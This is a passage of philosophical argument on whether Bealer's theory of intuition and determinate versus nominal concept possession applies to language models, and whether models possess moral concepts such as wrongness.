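Bealer's theory may not apply to models. He describes an intuition as "a genuine kind of conscious episode", and nobody has shown that any language model is conscious. If models aren't conscious, nothing seems true to them, so they have no intuitions. On Bealer's theory, they would then lack determinate possession even if their answers never changed, and evidence about prompt sensitivity would be irrelevant. If models are conscious, we would still need a reason to think their answers report how things seem to them.

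A model may be less like a person subject to framing effects than like Bealer's creature, whose guesses about mathematics are always right because cleverer beings put them into its mind. A model's moral verdicts may likewise be right because people worked out the answers and wrote them down. Bealer doesn't make this comparison, and it is imperfect because a model can also answer questions that nobody has written about.

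One could adapt the theory by replacing intuitions with dispositions to give certain answers. A model would then possess the concept of wrongness determinately if its answers could settle on the truth in better conditions. But Bealer's examples would no longer support the first step of the argument. They make it plausible that things would seem a certain way to a person who understood the concept, and we would need a separate argument to show that the same holds for the output of an unconscious system.

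Nominal possession is much easier to achieve, since Bealer allows that our ordinary practice of ascribing beliefs may be enough for it. People say that a dog or a small child believes something without supposing that it has an inner state with exactly that content. They talk about chatbots in the same way, as when they say that Claude thinks the man with the tea was paternalistic. If such talk is enough, models possess moral concepts in this weak sense even when their answers flip, just as the patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh still has beliefs about arthritis.
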